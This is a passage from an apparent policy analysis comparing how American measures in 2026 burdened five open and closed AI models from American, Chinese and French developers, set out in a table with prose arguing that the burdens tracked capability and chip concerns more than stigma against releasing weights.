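| American open (Ergo) | None reported; exempt from the August framework | The Straits Times: some officials considered restrictions on open weights | Promoted | Whether the exemption has any limit on ability |
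| American closed (Claude Fable) | Office of Sen. Schiff: up to eighteen days' shutdown in June. Dahlkamp and colleagues: voluntary review | Bessent's regulator | Neither promoted nor warned against | How freely a company can refuse a voluntary review |
| Chinese open (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Lau and colleagues: limits on renting chips abroad. Yeni Şafak: federal exclusion, for DeepSeek only | Axios: hosting order. NDTV: disclosure rule. Zhou: procurement bans | Warned against | Whether the August exemption formally includes it |
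| Chinese closed (Qwen4-Max) | The same chip limits. The Business Times: listing of an Alibaba subsidiary, over chips | Disclosure rule and procurement bans | Probably warned against | How officials will treat it, as it is only weeks old |
| Allied open (Mistral Large 4) | None reported | None aimed at French developers | Neither promoted nor warned against | Whether the August exemption formally includes it |

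American policy in 2026 burdened the closed American models, not the open ones. This counts against the idea that policymakers stigmatized releasing weights, but the closed models were also more capable, so policymakers acting on estimated risk would have burdened the same models.

American policy burdened Chinese open models more than French ones, which are just as open. The measures already in force are based largely on concerns about chips and suspected military links, and France gives American officials no similar reason to worry. The proposals to label or exclude Chinese models are better evidence of stigma against the developers, because several would apply regardless of a model's test results. Most of these proposals have not become policy.

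It is harder to tell whether openness made things worse for Chinese developers in particular. Openness gave American developers relief from the August reviews, but it gave no similar relief to Chinese developers, whose closed models were never going to take part. The formula for the five cases would show that difference as a penalty on Chinese openness, although nobody had imposed one. The hosting order would have been a real penalty, but the administration has not issued it.
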